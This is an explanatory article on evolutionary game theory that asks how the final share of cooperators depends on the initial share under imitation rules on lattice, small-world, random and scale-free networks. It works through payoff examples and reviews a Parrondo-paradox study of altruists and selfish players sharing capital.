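# Does the final share of cooperators depend on the initial share? Imitation on small-world and random networks

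## The question, the networks and the rules for copying

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread when the success of each one depends on how common the others are. John Maynard Smith brought it into biology by adapting economists' game theory, and biologists, economists and physicists now use it to ask why people and animals help one another even when helping puts them at a disadvantage. In many of these models, the players are connected in a network. A player either cooperates, giving up some of its own earnings to help its neighbours, or defects, accepting help and giving none. After each round the players compare what they have earned, and some of them copy a neighbour. They change their behaviour only by imitation, without planning ahead or working out a best strategy.

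If such a model runs for long enough, the share of cooperators usually settles at a fixed value or keeps fluctuating around a steady mean. How much does that final share depend on the initial share, the fraction of players who cooperated at the start? For a fully mixed population, in which everyone can interact with and copy everyone else, the answer can be calculated from a short equation. On a network, it depends on the game, the pattern of links and, more than one might expect, exactly how the players copy.

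A circle of twelve people shows how the final share of cooperators can depend on the initial share. Each person plays with the neighbour on either side. Two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.2 and the cooperator loses 0.1. After each round, everyone copies their higher-earning neighbour's strategy if that neighbour earned more than they did. If only two people, side by side, start as cooperators, each earns 0.9 and has a defector next door who earns 1.2, so both defect after one round. If three in a row start as cooperators, the middle one earns 2, so the outer two keep cooperating. The defectors next to them earn 1.2, more than either of their neighbours, so they don't switch either, and the circle stays at three cooperators. Six cooperators in a row also stay at six.

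If the same twelve people each play with all eleven others and copy whoever earned most, the initial share of cooperators no longer matters. With six cooperators, each cooperator earns 4.4 and each defector 7.2, so everyone defects from the second round on. Everyone also ends up defecting if the group starts with eleven cooperators and one defector.

### The initial-final curve

Even in the circle, the outcome depends on where the cooperators sit as well as how many there are. Six of them on every second seat would each lose 0.2 points and vanish at once. Researchers therefore usually scatter the initial cooperators at random, repeat the run many times and average the results. The initial-final curve plots the final share against the initial share, with all other settings fixed. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues computed such curves for networks of 4,000 players in *Robustness of Cooperation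 in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks*. They ran each simulation for at least 10,000 rounds, measured over 10,000 more, and averaged over at least 1,000 networks and starting arrangements.

*The topological issues of cooperation* (2011) reports that runs starting with few cooperators fall into two separate groups, one with no cooperators left and one with many, so the mean final share is not a typical outcome.

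As Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays any more. A population that starts with only cooperators or only defectors therefore stays that way, which fixes the two ends of the curve. Between those ends, the curve has four basic shapes.

The final share of cooperators can be independent of the initial share, so that every mixed start leads to the same final share, which may be zero, one or anything between. *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs* reports this on random networks once the connectivity exceeds 5. The final share can also jump at a threshold, with cooperation dying out below some initial share and taking over above it. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026) finds such a threshold, a critical initial mass of cooperators whose size depends on the payoffs.

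The curve can also rise and then level off, so that beyond some point extra initial cooperators make no difference. Poncela's group found this on random networks. When the payoff for defecting is high enough on these networks, the final share of cooperators stays at zero until the initial share reaches a threshold, then rises and levels off.

The last shape is the diagonal, on which the average final share equals the initial share. Suppose each player picks a random neighbour and copies them with probability one half, regardless of what either earned. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, a link between a cooperator and a defector is as likely to produce a new cooperator as a new defector, so the expected share does not change. The share varies a good deal within single runs, and a finite connected network eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors by chance, but the average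 across runs stays equal to the initial share.

Many studies compute only one point of this curve. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, ran one of the most systematic sets of simulations in the field and started most of them with 50 percent cooperators. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026) uses the same start. If that start leads to full cooperation, the curve could be flat, with full cooperation from nearly any initial share, or it could have a threshold at 44 percent. A population that starts with 30 percent cooperators would reach full cooperation in the first case but not in the second.

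### Small worlds, and three networks called random

Degree and clustering capture most of what matters about a network here. A player's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Clustering is the probability that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other.

Clustering depends on small details of how a network is built. On a square lattice where each player has four neighbours (up, down, left and right), no two of those neighbours are linked, so clustering is zero. If diagonal neighbours are included, each player has eight neighbours, and 12 of the 28 possible pairs are linked, so clustering is 3/7, or about 0.43. On a ring where each player is linked to the two nearest players on each side, 3 of the 6 possible pairs are linked, so clustering is 1/2.

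A small-world network starts from an orderly pattern of this kind. The original method is to take the ring and, for a small fraction of the links, move one end to a randomly chosen player. Most neighbourhoods stay intact, so clustering falls only slowly, but distances between players fall sharply. On a square lattice of 10,000 players, the typical distance between two players is of the order of 100 steps, the square root of the population. On a random network of the same size with four links per player, it is about ln 10,000 / ln 4, or roughly 7. Szabó and Fáth note that moving little more than 1 percent of the links is enough to reduce distances to the random-network level.

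Moving one end of a link takes a neighbour from one player and gives it to another, so degrees become slightly unequal. Roca and colleagues avoided this by starting from square lattices and reshuffling links with a probability of 0.01 while keeping every player's degree unchanged. Any difference they saw therefore came from the shortcuts and not from unequal degrees.

A four-neighbour lattice has no triangles and therefore no clustering, so rewiring it only shortens distances. *Selective altruism in collective games* (Zappalà, Pluchino and Rapisarda, 2014) builds its small world from this lattice, with a rewiring probability of 0.02, and wrongly describes it as highly clustered like a regular lattice. Its simulations, in which altruists and selfish players share capital, are unusual in plotting the final share against the whole range of initial shares, but a comparison with eight-neighbour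 small worlds has to allow for the missing triangles. The amount of rewiring also differs between studies. *Social dilemmas, network reciprocity and the small-world property* (2024) uses a probability of 0.1 for its small world and complete rewiring for its random network.

"Random network" is an even looser label, and at least three different constructions carry it.

In a random regular graph, every player has the same number of partners (the same degree), and only the choice of partners is random. Completely rewiring a square lattice while keeping all degrees equal produces such a graph. Short loops become vanishingly rare as the network grows, so the network around any player looks like a branching tree, although long loops still connect the branches. A random regular graph is the natural comparison for a lattice because both limit each player to the same number of fixed partners, but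 only the lattice has a spatial arrangement.

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, each pair of players is linked independently with the same probability, which is z/(N − 1) for N players and a mean degree z. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* uses this setting with 1,000 players and mean degrees of 4 and 16. The degrees follow a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 4, about 2 percent of the players have no neighbours and about 5 percent have eight or more. Researchers often keep only the largest connected piece. Poncela and colleagues point out that cooperation does clearly better on Erdős–Rényi graphs than on random regular ones, even though the variation in degree looks minor.

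A growing random tree starts with one player and adds the others one at a time, linking each to one randomly chosen earlier player. Zappalà and colleagues used 1,936 players for what they call their random network. A tree of that size has 1,935 links, so its mean degree is just under 2. It has no loops, so removing any one link cuts the population in two. In a large tree of this kind, about half the players have only one neighbour to copy. A result for "random networks" from this construction may have little to do with a result from the other two.

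### One payoff table, four games

Most of the models use a game between two players with two strategies. Fixing the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0 leaves two free numbers:

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 1 | S |
| A defector earns | T | 0 |

T measures the temptation to defect. If T exceeds 1, defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one. S measures the risk of cooperating. If S is negative, a cooperator who meets a defector gets a lower payoff than a defector who meets another defector. The two conditions can hold or fail independently, which gives four games.

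In the prisoner's dilemma, T > 1 and S < 0, so defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The name comes from two arrested suspects, each of whom gains by incriminating the other, though both would be better off if neither talked.

In the stag hunt (T < 1, S < 0), cooperating is still risky, but there is no temptation to defect against a cooperator. In Rousseau's story, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by doing what the other does, and the danger is going after the stag alone.

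In the snowdrift game (T > 1, S > 0), two people are stuck at opposite ends of a road blocked by snow. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Biologists call this game hawk-dove. In the harmony game (T < 1, S > 0), cooperation always gives the higher payoff.

Simulations usually keep S between −1 and 1 and T between 0 and 2, so that each game fills a square of equal size in the S–T plane. Many prisoner's dilemma studies, including that of Poncela and colleagues, set S to 0, on the border with snowdrift. This is the mildest version of the dilemma, and its results may not carry over to games where S is below 0 and an exploited cooperator is penalized.

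### Three ways to copy a neighbour

In the standard set-up, a player plays once with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. The player then compares this total, u, with a neighbour's total, v, and starts the next round from zero.

Under the copy-the-best rule, which many papers call unconditional imitation, the player finds the neighbour with the largest v and adopts that neighbour's strategy if v > u. Otherwise the player keeps its current strategy. The rule is deterministic, except possibly when there are ties.

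Under proportional imitation, or the replicator rule, the player picks one neighbour at random and copies with probability

(v − u) / Φ if v > u, and 0 otherwise,

where Φ is the larger of the two players' degrees times [max(1, T) − min(0, S)]. This divisor is the largest payoff gap that could occur, so the probability never exceeds 1. Dirk Helbing first showed that this kind of copying reproduces the standard equation of evolutionary dynamics, and Karl Schlag later proved the rule optimal under certain limits on information, a history that Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, recount.

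The Fermi rule, named after a formula from physics, also starts with a random neighbour, but the player copies with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(v − u)]).

The parameter β sets how strongly payoffs affect the decision to copy. Many authors write its inverse as K and call it noise. Under this rule, a player sometimes copies a neighbour who did worse. As β approaches zero, every decision approaches a coin toss, which leads to the diagonal curve.

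Take T = 0.5 and S = −0.4, with four neighbours for everyone. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Next to it stands a defector who has no other cooperator around and earns 0.5. Suppose that each, where the rule calls for a random choice, has picked the other to compare with:

| Rule | Defector copies the cooperator | Cooperator copies the defector |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-the-best | certain, if no other neighbour earns more | never |
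| Proportional imitation | 0.125 | 0 |
| Fermi, β = 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fermi, β = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The same gap of 0.7 points can therefore mean a certain switch, a one-in-eight chance of switching, or almost nothing. Multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't affect the first two rules, but under the Fermi rule it is equivalent to multiplying β by ten. Adding a constant to every payoff is harmless if everyone has the same number of neighbours, but otherwise it favours those with the most.

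Players can switch strategies all at once or one at a time. With synchronous updating, everyone compares earnings from the same round and all switches take effect together, as in a species with separate generations. With asynchronous (or random sequential) updating, one randomly chosen player reconsiders while everyone else keeps their strategy, and a time step consists of as many of these events as there are players. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance argued in 1993 that cooperation in a well-known case where it had survived vanished under asynchronous updating. Roca and colleagues ran both schemes over the full range of games and found little difference for most of them. The main exception was the copy-the-best rule in one part of the snowdrift region.

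### The fully mixed reference

A network effect is a departure from what happens without a network, so the fully mixed case needs working out first. Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population where everyone plays with everyone. Per partner, a cooperator earns on average

f_C = x + (1 − x)S,

and a defector earns

f_D = xT.

Now apply proportional imitation. Choose a player at random and a second player for the first to look at. With probability (1 − x)x the first is a defector and the second a cooperator, and a switch then adds a cooperator. With the same probability the roles are reversed and a switch removes one. Only the switch towards the higher earner can occur, and its probability is proportional to the gap. The expected change is therefore proportional to x(1 − x) times the gap, whichever sign the gap has. With a suitable unit of time this is the replicator equation,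 which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

The replicator equation rests on four assumptions, which Roca and colleagues list in their review: an infinite population, encounters with everyone or with a random sample, no mutation, and change in proportion to the payoff difference. Putting the players on a network violates the second assumption, and replacing proportional imitation with another rule generally violates the fourth.

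Everything about the outcome follows from the sign of the gap,

f_C − f_D = S + x(1 − S − T).

The difference between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs changes linearly with x, from S when cooperators are rare to 1 − T when nearly everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma both values are negative, so cooperators always earn less and the population goes to full defection from any mixed start. In the harmony game both are positive, so cooperation takes over from any mixed start. The initial-final curve is therefore flat in both games, at 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and at 1 in the harmony game.

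In snowdrift and the stag hunt the line crosses zero once, at

x_e = S / (S + T − 1).

Whether the share moves towards x_e or away from it depends on the direction in which the gap crosses zero. In the snowdrift game the gap is positive when cooperators are few and negative when they are many, so the share moves towards x_e from either side. With S = 0.3 and T = 1.2, it settles at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, whether it began at 5 percent or 95 percent. The curve is again flat, but at an intermediate height.

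That result depends on gradual copying. If the same population used copy-the-best with synchronous updating, everyone would switch at once to whichever strategy earned more. From 50 percent cooperators, who earn 0.65 per partner against 0.60 for defectors, the whole population would cooperate in the next round and stay there. From 70 percent, where defectors earn 0.84 against 0.79 for cooperators, everyone would defect. One-at-a-time updating restores the mixture, because the advantage switches to defectors as soon as the share of cooperators passes 60 percent.

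In the stag hunt the line crosses in the other direction, so the population moves away from x_e. With the payoffs of the copying example, S = −0.4 and T = 0.5, the threshold is −0.4/−0.9 = 0.444, where both strategies earn 0.222. If 40 percent cooperate at the start, cooperators earn 0.16 and defectors earn 0.20. Some cooperators switch, which leaves the rest with fewer cooperating partners. By the time the share has fallen to 20 percent, cooperators lose 0.12 per encounter while defectors still gain 0.10, and cooperation eventually disappears. If 50 percent cooperate at the start, cooperators earn 0.30 and defectors earn 0.25. At 80 percent the payoffs are 0.72 and 0.40, and cooperation spreads to the whole population. The initial-final curve is therefore a single step from 0 to 1 at 44.4 percent.

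The stag hunt is the only one of the four games in which the initial share affects the outcome in a fully mixed population. Roca and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of proportional imitation on a complete network. The step lies below an initial share x₀ whenever −S/(1 − T) is less than x₀/(1 − x₀). Across the stag hunt square, where S runs from −1 to 0 and T from 0 to 1, a quarter of the games therefore reach full cooperation from an initial share of one third, half of them from a share of one half, and three quarters from a share of two thirds.

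## Altruists and selfish players in a capital-sharing game

*How altruism can pay in a collective game* (Zappalà, Pluchino and Rapisarda, 2014), the capital-sharing study mentioned earlier, traces the initial-final curve on four networks but uses none of the four games above. It was published in *Physica A* as *Selective altruism in collective games*. Players gamble against a casino, and some of them give away part of their capital. Because players keep their capital from one turn to the next, a player's comparison with a neighbour covers everything the two have won, lost, given and received since the start. In the standard set-up, it covers only the last round.

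### Two losing games that win together

The gambling part comes from the physicist Juan Parrondo. A player wins or loses one unit of capital at each turn. In game A the player tosses a coin that wins with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε is a small bias in the casino's favour. In game B the player tosses a bad coin, which wins with probability 1/10 − ε, if their capital is a multiple of three, and otherwise a good coin, which wins with probability 3/4 − ε. A player who plays only A or only B loses in the long run, but one who chooses between them at random on each turn wins in the long run if ε is small enough, a result known as Parrondo's paradox.

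Parrondo and Dinís (2014), in *Brownian motion and gambling*, explain it by counting how often the player has to use the bad coin. Set ε to zero and let π₀ be the fraction of turns on which the capital is a multiple of three. The chance of winning a turn of game B is then

π₀ × 1/10 + (1 − π₀) × 3/4,

which equals 1/2 when π₀ = 5/13, or about 0.385. Game B on its own produces exactly this fraction, so it is a fair game. The fraction is above 1/3 because the capital tends to shuttle. A player with 9 units will probably lose and drop to 8, then probably win and return to 9, where the bad coin is waiting again.

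If the capital were a multiple of three on only 1/3 of the turns, the chance of winning game B would be 8/15, or 53.3 percent. Game A moves this fraction, π₀, toward 1/3 because it raises or lowers the capital regardless of its current value, which breaks up the shuttling. In an even random mix of the two games, π₀ falls to about 0.346 and the player wins 51.3 percent of all turns. A small bias against the player does not cancel this gain.

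In *Capital Redistribution Brings Wealth by Parrondo's Paradox*, Toral replaced game A with a gift. At each step, a randomly chosen player either plays game B or gives one unit of capital to another player, with equal probability. Gifts leave the total capital unchanged, but in his simulations of 200 players the average capital rose, whereas it fell when everyone played only game B. Each gift changes the capital of both the giver and the receiver, so it disturbs the back-and-forth movement of two players' capital at once.

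Ethier and Lee (2011), in *Parrondo's paradox via redistribution of wealth*, proved that the mix wins for any group of two or more players. When ε is zero, their formula gives an average gain of 48/1609, or about 0.03 units, per turn, whatever the population size, compared with about 0.025 for a single player who mixes A and B.

The effect does not require generosity. Toral also obtained a winning mix when capital flowed only from richer players to poorer neighbours. *Passive network evolution promotes group welfare in complex networks* (Ye, Hang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gifts with random rewiring of the network. The rewiring alternates with a version of game B in which a player's odds depend on whether it is richer than its neighbours. In one example, rewiring turned a loss of 0.0035 units per round into a gain of 0.009.

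### Giving to anyone, and giving only to altruists

Zappalà and colleagues divided Toral's population into selfish players, who play only game B, and altruists, who choose at random on each turn between playing game B and making a gift. The bias ε is 0.005 throughout. Before letting players copy one another, they tested different fixed shares of altruists in a fully mixed population of 10,000. The average capital of the whole population fell when fewer than about 20 percent of players were altruists and rose when more were.

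The altruists themselves did badly. A naive altruist, who gives to anyone, gives away half a unit per turn on average. If the share of altruists is f, every player receives f/2 units per turn. From gifts alone, an altruist therefore loses (1 − f)/2 per turn and a selfish player gains f/2. With equal numbers of each, the altruists lose 25 units over 100 turns and the selfish players gain 25. Even when everyone is an altruist, game B adds only about 2.5 units per player over 100 turns at this bias, so altruists can gain overall only if f is above about 0.95. In the simulations, they also start to gain at about this share.

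Copying, though, depends on the difference between the two groups, not on whether altruists are gaining or losing. A selfish player is always about half a unit per turn ahead of a naive altruist. In this respect naive altruism resembles cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

A selective altruist gives only to other altruists, so players must know who the altruists are. Zappalà and colleagues took the idea from indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a reputation for helping. The gifts now circulate among the altruists, who all profit from game B. Selfish players receive nothing and lose about 0.9 units per 100 turns, the rate at which a lone player loses at game B. The researchers found that neither group's average gain depended much on the share of altruists. Selective altruists therefore do better than selfish players by roughly 3.4 units per 100 turns at any share, much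 as cooperators do better in the harmony game. One would expect them to take over in a fully mixed population.

### Copying the richest of 10,000

They do take over. In the fully mixed runs, a randomly chosen player finds the richest of the other players before its turn. If that player is richer than the chosen player, the chosen player adopts its strategy with a probability of 0.01. This is the copy-the-best rule with accumulated capital as the payoff and a low probability of copying.

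When 99 percent of players began as naive altruists, the share of altruists fell steadily towards zero. The selfish players grew richer for about 150 turns. After that there were too few altruists to support them, and by about turn 800 the population was almost entirely selfish and everyone was losing. When 1 percent of players began as selective altruists, the share of altruists rose towards 100 percent. Average capital fell for about the first 75 turns, while most players were still selfish, and then rose. Both results are averages over 50 runs.

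These runs used only one starting share for each type of altruist, so they do not give a full curve of final share against initial share for the fully mixed population. In both cases, though, the winning strategy started from nearly its least favourable share. If selective altruists can take over from 1 percent, they should be able to do so from 30 percent. The final share is presumably 100 percent for selective altruists and zero for naive ones, whatever the initial share.

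Players switch strategies slowly because the copying probability is low. While the richest player is an altruist, each selfish player has about a 1 percent chance per turn of switching. At that rate, 5 percent of them would still be selfish after 300 turns, and almost none after 1,000. The delay also gives the better strategy time to build a clear lead. After 50 turns, the average selective altruist is less than 2 units ahead of the average selfish player, and luck can easily outweigh that lead in any single comparison.

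### The curves on four networks

For the network runs, the researchers restricted both gifts and copying to neighbours. They used 1,936 players and raised the copying probability from 0.01 to 1, so a player always copied its richest neighbour if that neighbour was richer than itself. They varied the initial share of altruists from 1 to 99 percent, placed the altruists at random, and averaged 20 runs for each point. On every network except the scale-free one, they recorded the final share after 10,000 turns.

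The lattice is a square of 44 by 44 players with open edges and 3,784 links. The small-world network is the same lattice with about 76 of its links rewired. The "random network" is the growing random tree described earlier. The fourth network is scale-free. Its newcomers are more likely to link to players who already have many links, so a few players become hubs with far more neighbours than the rest.

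| Network | Naive altruists | Selective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed | vanish (from 99 percent) | take over (from 1 percent) |
| Square lattice | vanish from every start | stop at a level that depends on the initial share |
| Small world | vanish from every start | much as on the lattice |
| Growing random tree | end near their initial share | similar to the lattice |
| Scale-free | reach nearly 100 percent from starts above about 20 percent; all or nothing below | reach nearly 100 percent from every start |

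The population on the scale-free network settled so quickly that the researchers measured the final share after only 300 turns. When naive altruists started below 20 percent of the population, their final share was near 100 percent in some runs and near zero in others, so the researchers averaged 200 runs instead of 20. The average in that part of the curve therefore reflects the proportion of runs in which altruists took over. Zappalà and colleagues suggested that 20 percent might be a threshold and left a closer analysis for later.

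Selective altruists earn more than selfish players on average, and an initial share of only 1 percent is enough for them to take over a fully mixed population. On the lattice, they unexpectedly stop spreading before they take over, and their final share increases with their initial share.

### Why selfish clusters survive

After a burst of changes in the first few turns, the players on the lattice settle into solid clusters of altruists and of selfish players. Zappalà and colleagues traced this to the capital of the players along the borders.

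An altruist gives half a unit per turn however many altruist neighbours it has, as long as it has at least one. With four altruist neighbours, it gives each of them an eighth of a unit per turn on average. With three, it gives each a sixth. What an altruist receives depends on how many altruists are around it and on how many others those altruists give to. The rules therefore imply the following balances, in units per turn:

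| Selective altruist's position | Gives | Receives | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep inside a cluster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One row behind a straight border | 0.5 | 0.542 | +0.042 |
| On a straight border | 0.5 | 0.458 | −0.042 |
| Next to a single selfish player | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Alone in front of a straight border | 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

Game B adds about 0.025 per turn to each altruist's balance, and costs each selfish player about 0.009.

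Altruists on the border give as much as other altruists but receive less, so they become poor. Selfish players across the border therefore never copy them, and can't see the richer altruists one row further back.

The border altruists are poorer than their selfish neighbours, but they remain altruists because each player copies its richest neighbour, and theirs is an altruist inside the cluster. They stay poor, and the border does not move. Because capital accumulates, the gaps tend to widen with time, and the border becomes harder to shift.

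The argument depends on the copying rule. If players looked at one random neighbour, an altruist on the border would sometimes see a richer selfish player and switch. Copying the best of all neighbours prevents this. Groups of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma can survive under the same rule for a related reason.

On a straight border the protection is fairly weak. Once game B is included, an altruist there loses about 0.017 units per turn, while the selfish player opposite loses 0.009. A run of luck could easily make the altruist richer for a while, and the selfish player would then switch. But the new altruist sits alone in front of the border, as in the last row of the table, and quickly becomes poor, so its selfish neighbours have little reason to copy it. This would explain why the clusters in the simulations change more and more slowly before they freeze, though Zappalà and colleagues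 did not analyse the borders in this detail.

A single selfish player surrounded by altruists can survive for the same reason. Each of its four neighbours is one altruist neighbour short and becomes poor, so the selfish player has nobody richer to copy. Pockets like this can keep the share of selective altruists below 100 percent even when it starts very high.

### The smallest group that lasts

A single altruist among selfish players cannot last, because it has nobody to exchange gifts with. The smallest stable group that Zappalà and colleagues found is a cross of five altruists, with one in the middle and one on each of its four sides. The outer players can give only to the middle one, so each turn the middle player receives 2 units and gives away 0.5, while each outer player gives 0.5 and receives 0.125. The outer players keep copying the middle one as it grows rich and they grow poor,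 while the selfish players around the cross see only the outer ones.

In a row of three altruists, the middle player also grows rich, because it receives 1 unit per turn and gives 0.5. Its two selfish neighbours see how rich it is and copy it, which turns the row into a cross. Selfish neighbours keep copying a rich altruist in this way until it has none left.

Complete crosses are very rare at low initial shares. At a 5 percent start, the chance that a given player and all four of its neighbours are altruists is 0.05⁵. Multiplied by 1,936 players, this gives an expected 0.0006 crosses. The expected number is about 0.6 at a 20 percent start and about 60 at 50 percent. Yet the study's final pictures show clusters of altruists in runs that started at 5 and 10 percent. Copying in the first few turns must therefore have built nearly all of these clusters. This is an inference from the arithmetic,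 as the study does not follow individual groups from the start.

The rules suggest how this could happen. Starting with 5 percent altruists gives about nine pairs of adjacent altruists on the lattice, and one or two altruists with at least two altruist neighbours. Everyone begins with zero capital, which counts as a multiple of three, so about nine in ten players lose their first toss of game B. An altruist who has just received a gift is then one or two units of capital ahead of most of its neighbours. Since copying is certain, those neighbours adopt its strategy at their next turn, and a pair can grow into a cross almost at once. Elsewhere, a lucky selfish player can convert a pair of altruists just as fast.

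If this is right, the final share depends on the initial share because clusters grow mainly during a short opening phase. With more altruists at the start, clusters can grow from more places before their borders become fixed. A fully mixed population has no borders, and everyone can see the richest altruist.

The same reasoning may explain why the small-world network gives nearly the same curve as the lattice. Suppose a rewired link connects a rich altruist inside a cluster to a selfish player far away. The selfish player copies the altruist and starts giving half a unit per turn to its only altruist neighbour, who sends little back. It becomes poor, so the selfish players around it do not copy it. Each such link would convert one player, and there are only about 76 of them. Zappalà and colleagues say only that long-range links may deform the clusters.

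### Why naive altruists survive on some networks

On the lattice, a naive altruist with four neighbours never receives more than it gives. If m of its neighbours are altruists, it receives m/8 units per turn and gives away 1/2. A selfish player in the same position receives the same amount and gives nothing. With only one altruist neighbour, it receives 0.125 per turn, well above the 0.025 that an altruist deep inside a cluster makes from game B. The richest player near any border is therefore usually selfish, and the altruists disappear from the border inwards.

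This changes when some players have many more neighbours than others. In a growing tree, for example, a player often has five neighbours who have no other links. If all five are naive altruists, they give everything to the middle player, who receives 2.5 units per turn and keeps 2 of them even if that player is also an altruist. Each outer player can receive at most 0.1. The middle player will therefore be the richest whether altruist or not, and the others will copy it.

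Some evidence for this comes from a related game. *Social dynamics and Parrondo's paradox* (Lai and Cheong, 2020) reviews simulations in which players on a scale-free network give to random neighbours and never change strategy. The players with the most neighbours ended up richest.

Zappalà and colleagues find it unexpected that the final share of naive altruists on the tree is close to the initial share, and they do not explain why. They report only that the number of altruists drops suddenly at first and then rises by about the same amount. The advantage of well-connected players may explain this. Because the altruists start in random positions, the chance that a locally dominant player is an altruist equals the initial share. If all of that player's neighbours end up copying it, the average final share will be close to the initial share too. Copying at random, without regard to capital,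 would produce the same average, but players here always copy the richest.

This also suggests a reason for the drop and recovery. A selfish player in the middle grows rich first, because it keeps everything it receives, but it loses its income once its neighbours copy it and stop giving. An altruist in the middle keeps receiving gifts from its altruistic neighbours, so it can eventually overtake selfish players who were richer early on, and some of the players who had copied them then copy the altruist instead.

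On the scale-free network this process could go much further, because the hubs reach most of the population. An altruistic hub that survives the first few turns keeps growing richer, while the selfish hubs do not. When the initial share of altruists is above 20 percent, at least one such hub may nearly always survive. With fewer altruists, none may survive in some runs, which would produce the all-or-nothing outcomes. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for why the gains and losses on the tree balance so closely at every initial share.

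Single runs can also end very differently even when their average equals the initial share. Suppose naive altruists start at 50 percent on the tree. If they took over in half of the runs and vanished in the other half, the average would be 50 percent and the standard deviation close to 50 percentage points. If they instead took over or vanished independently in each of about 100 parts of the tree, every run would end near 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

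The study's description supports the second case. The researchers left out the error bars for naive altruists at low initial shares on the scale-free network, because the outcome was always close to zero or to 100 percent. For the tree, they drew error bars around each average and described a drop and recovery that left the final share unchanged. The naive altruists on the tree therefore probably ended close to their initial share in most individual runs, as well as on average.

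### How much of the difference comes from the network?

Zappalà and colleagues conclude that the lattice prevents selective altruism from spreading to everyone. Their account of the frozen borders supports this, but the comparison with the fully mixed population does not isolate the network's effect, because they also changed the population size from 10,000 to 1,936 and the copying probability from 0.01 to 1.

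The copying probability could matter a great deal. In the fully mixed population, the richest player after the first few tosses is ahead by luck. Within a few turns, almost everyone has looked at that player or another early leader, and if copying were certain, they would adopt the leader's strategy. From a start with 1 percent selective altruists, the early leaders would most likely be selfish, and altruism would probably die out in most runs. From a start with 99 percent naive altruists, the leaders would most likely be altruists, and the selfish minority would usually vanish before its advantage could show. Both of the fully mixed results could therefore reverse, because they depend on copying being slow enough for the average gains of the two strategies to outweigh early luck.

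A fully mixed run with 1,936 players and copying with probability 1 would settle whether fast copying causes some of the dependence on the initial share seen on the lattice. It does if the outcome of the mixed run also depends on the initial share. A lattice run with slow copying would be just as useful, because it would show whether borders still freeze when clusters do not form in the first few turns.

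The comparison between the lattice and the small world is much cleaner because only about 76 links differ. It shows that a few shortcuts hardly affect this game on a lattice without clustering.

The tree differs from the lattice in three ways that might explain why naive altruists survive there: its links are random, its players have few neighbours, and some players have many more neighbours than others. A random regular graph with four neighbours per player would keep the random links and remove the other two differences. If naive altruists survive on the tree because of its well-connected players, they should vanish on this graph, as they do on the lattice.

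Later work has not filled these gaps. The University of Catania's record of the paper by Zappalà and colleagues lists three Scopus citations. Lai and Cheong describe the fully mixed results in their review but not the network curves. In *Effects of behavioral patterns and network topology structures on Parrondo's paradox*, Ye, Cheong and colleagues (2016) compared lattices, random networks and scale-free networks in a game where players can give freely, but their players never copy one another. They found that the mix of games wins for a larger range of coin probabilities on networks where the number of neighbours varies more.

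*A Game of Tax Evasion* (Di Mauro, Pluchino and Biondo, 2018) turns the altruists into taxpayers and the selfish players into tax evaders. On each turn everyone gains 1 unit, a taxpayer gives 2 units to randomly chosen players, and an evader pays a penalty of 3 units with probability 0.4. If the two groups stay fixed, these rules imply that, on average, evaders profit when more than 10 percent of the population pays tax, the population as a whole profits when more than about 17 percent does, and taxpayers profit only when more than 50 percent does.

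These thresholds concern who profits at a given share of taxpayers, and they would not appear as thresholds in a curve of final share against initial share. An evader loses an average of 1.2 units per turn and a taxpayer gives away 2, so evaders are always 0.8 units ahead. If players in a fully mixed population copied whoever earned more, tax evasion would spread from any mixed start, even one in which 90 percent paid and every taxpayer was making a profit. In Di Mauro and colleagues' version with switching, people also respond to their ethical commitment, their satisfaction with public services and their neighbours' opinions.

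## Copying the most successful neighbour in the prisoner's dilemma

In the capital-sharing game, the borders between altruists and selfish players stopped moving when players copied their richest neighbour, so the final share of altruists on the lattice depended on the initial share. Under the same rule in the prisoner's dilemma, groups of cooperators can stay fixed, grow across most of the network, or have edges that move back and forth indefinitely.

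Most of the studies in this section use the mildest version of the game, with S = 0 and T between 1 and 2. Players then earn points only from cooperating neighbours. A cooperator earns 1 from each and a defector earns T. All players update their strategies at the same time, so the network and the starting arrangement determine the whole run, except when there are ties.

### The contest at the edge of a group

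With these payoffs, a player's earnings depend only on its own strategy and on how many of its neighbours cooperate. A cooperator with s₁ cooperating neighbours earns s₁, and a defector with s₀ cooperating neighbours earns T × s₀. To earn more than a neighbouring defector, a cooperator therefore needs more cooperating neighbours than the defector has, which it can get by belonging to a group of cooperators.

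In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) calculates the payoffs for a three-by-three block of cooperators on an eight-neighbour lattice, with defectors everywhere else. The cooperator in the centre earns 8, the four at the corners earn 3 each, and the other four earn 5 each. The highest-earning defectors each have three cooperating neighbours and earn 3T.

If T is below 5/3, those defectors earn less than the 5 points of the cooperator facing them, so they switch and the block grows. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block stays as it is. The defectors earn more than any neighbouring cooperator, so they keep defecting. The cooperators at the edge keep cooperating because each of them neighbours the middle player, whose 8 points exceed the defectors' 3T.

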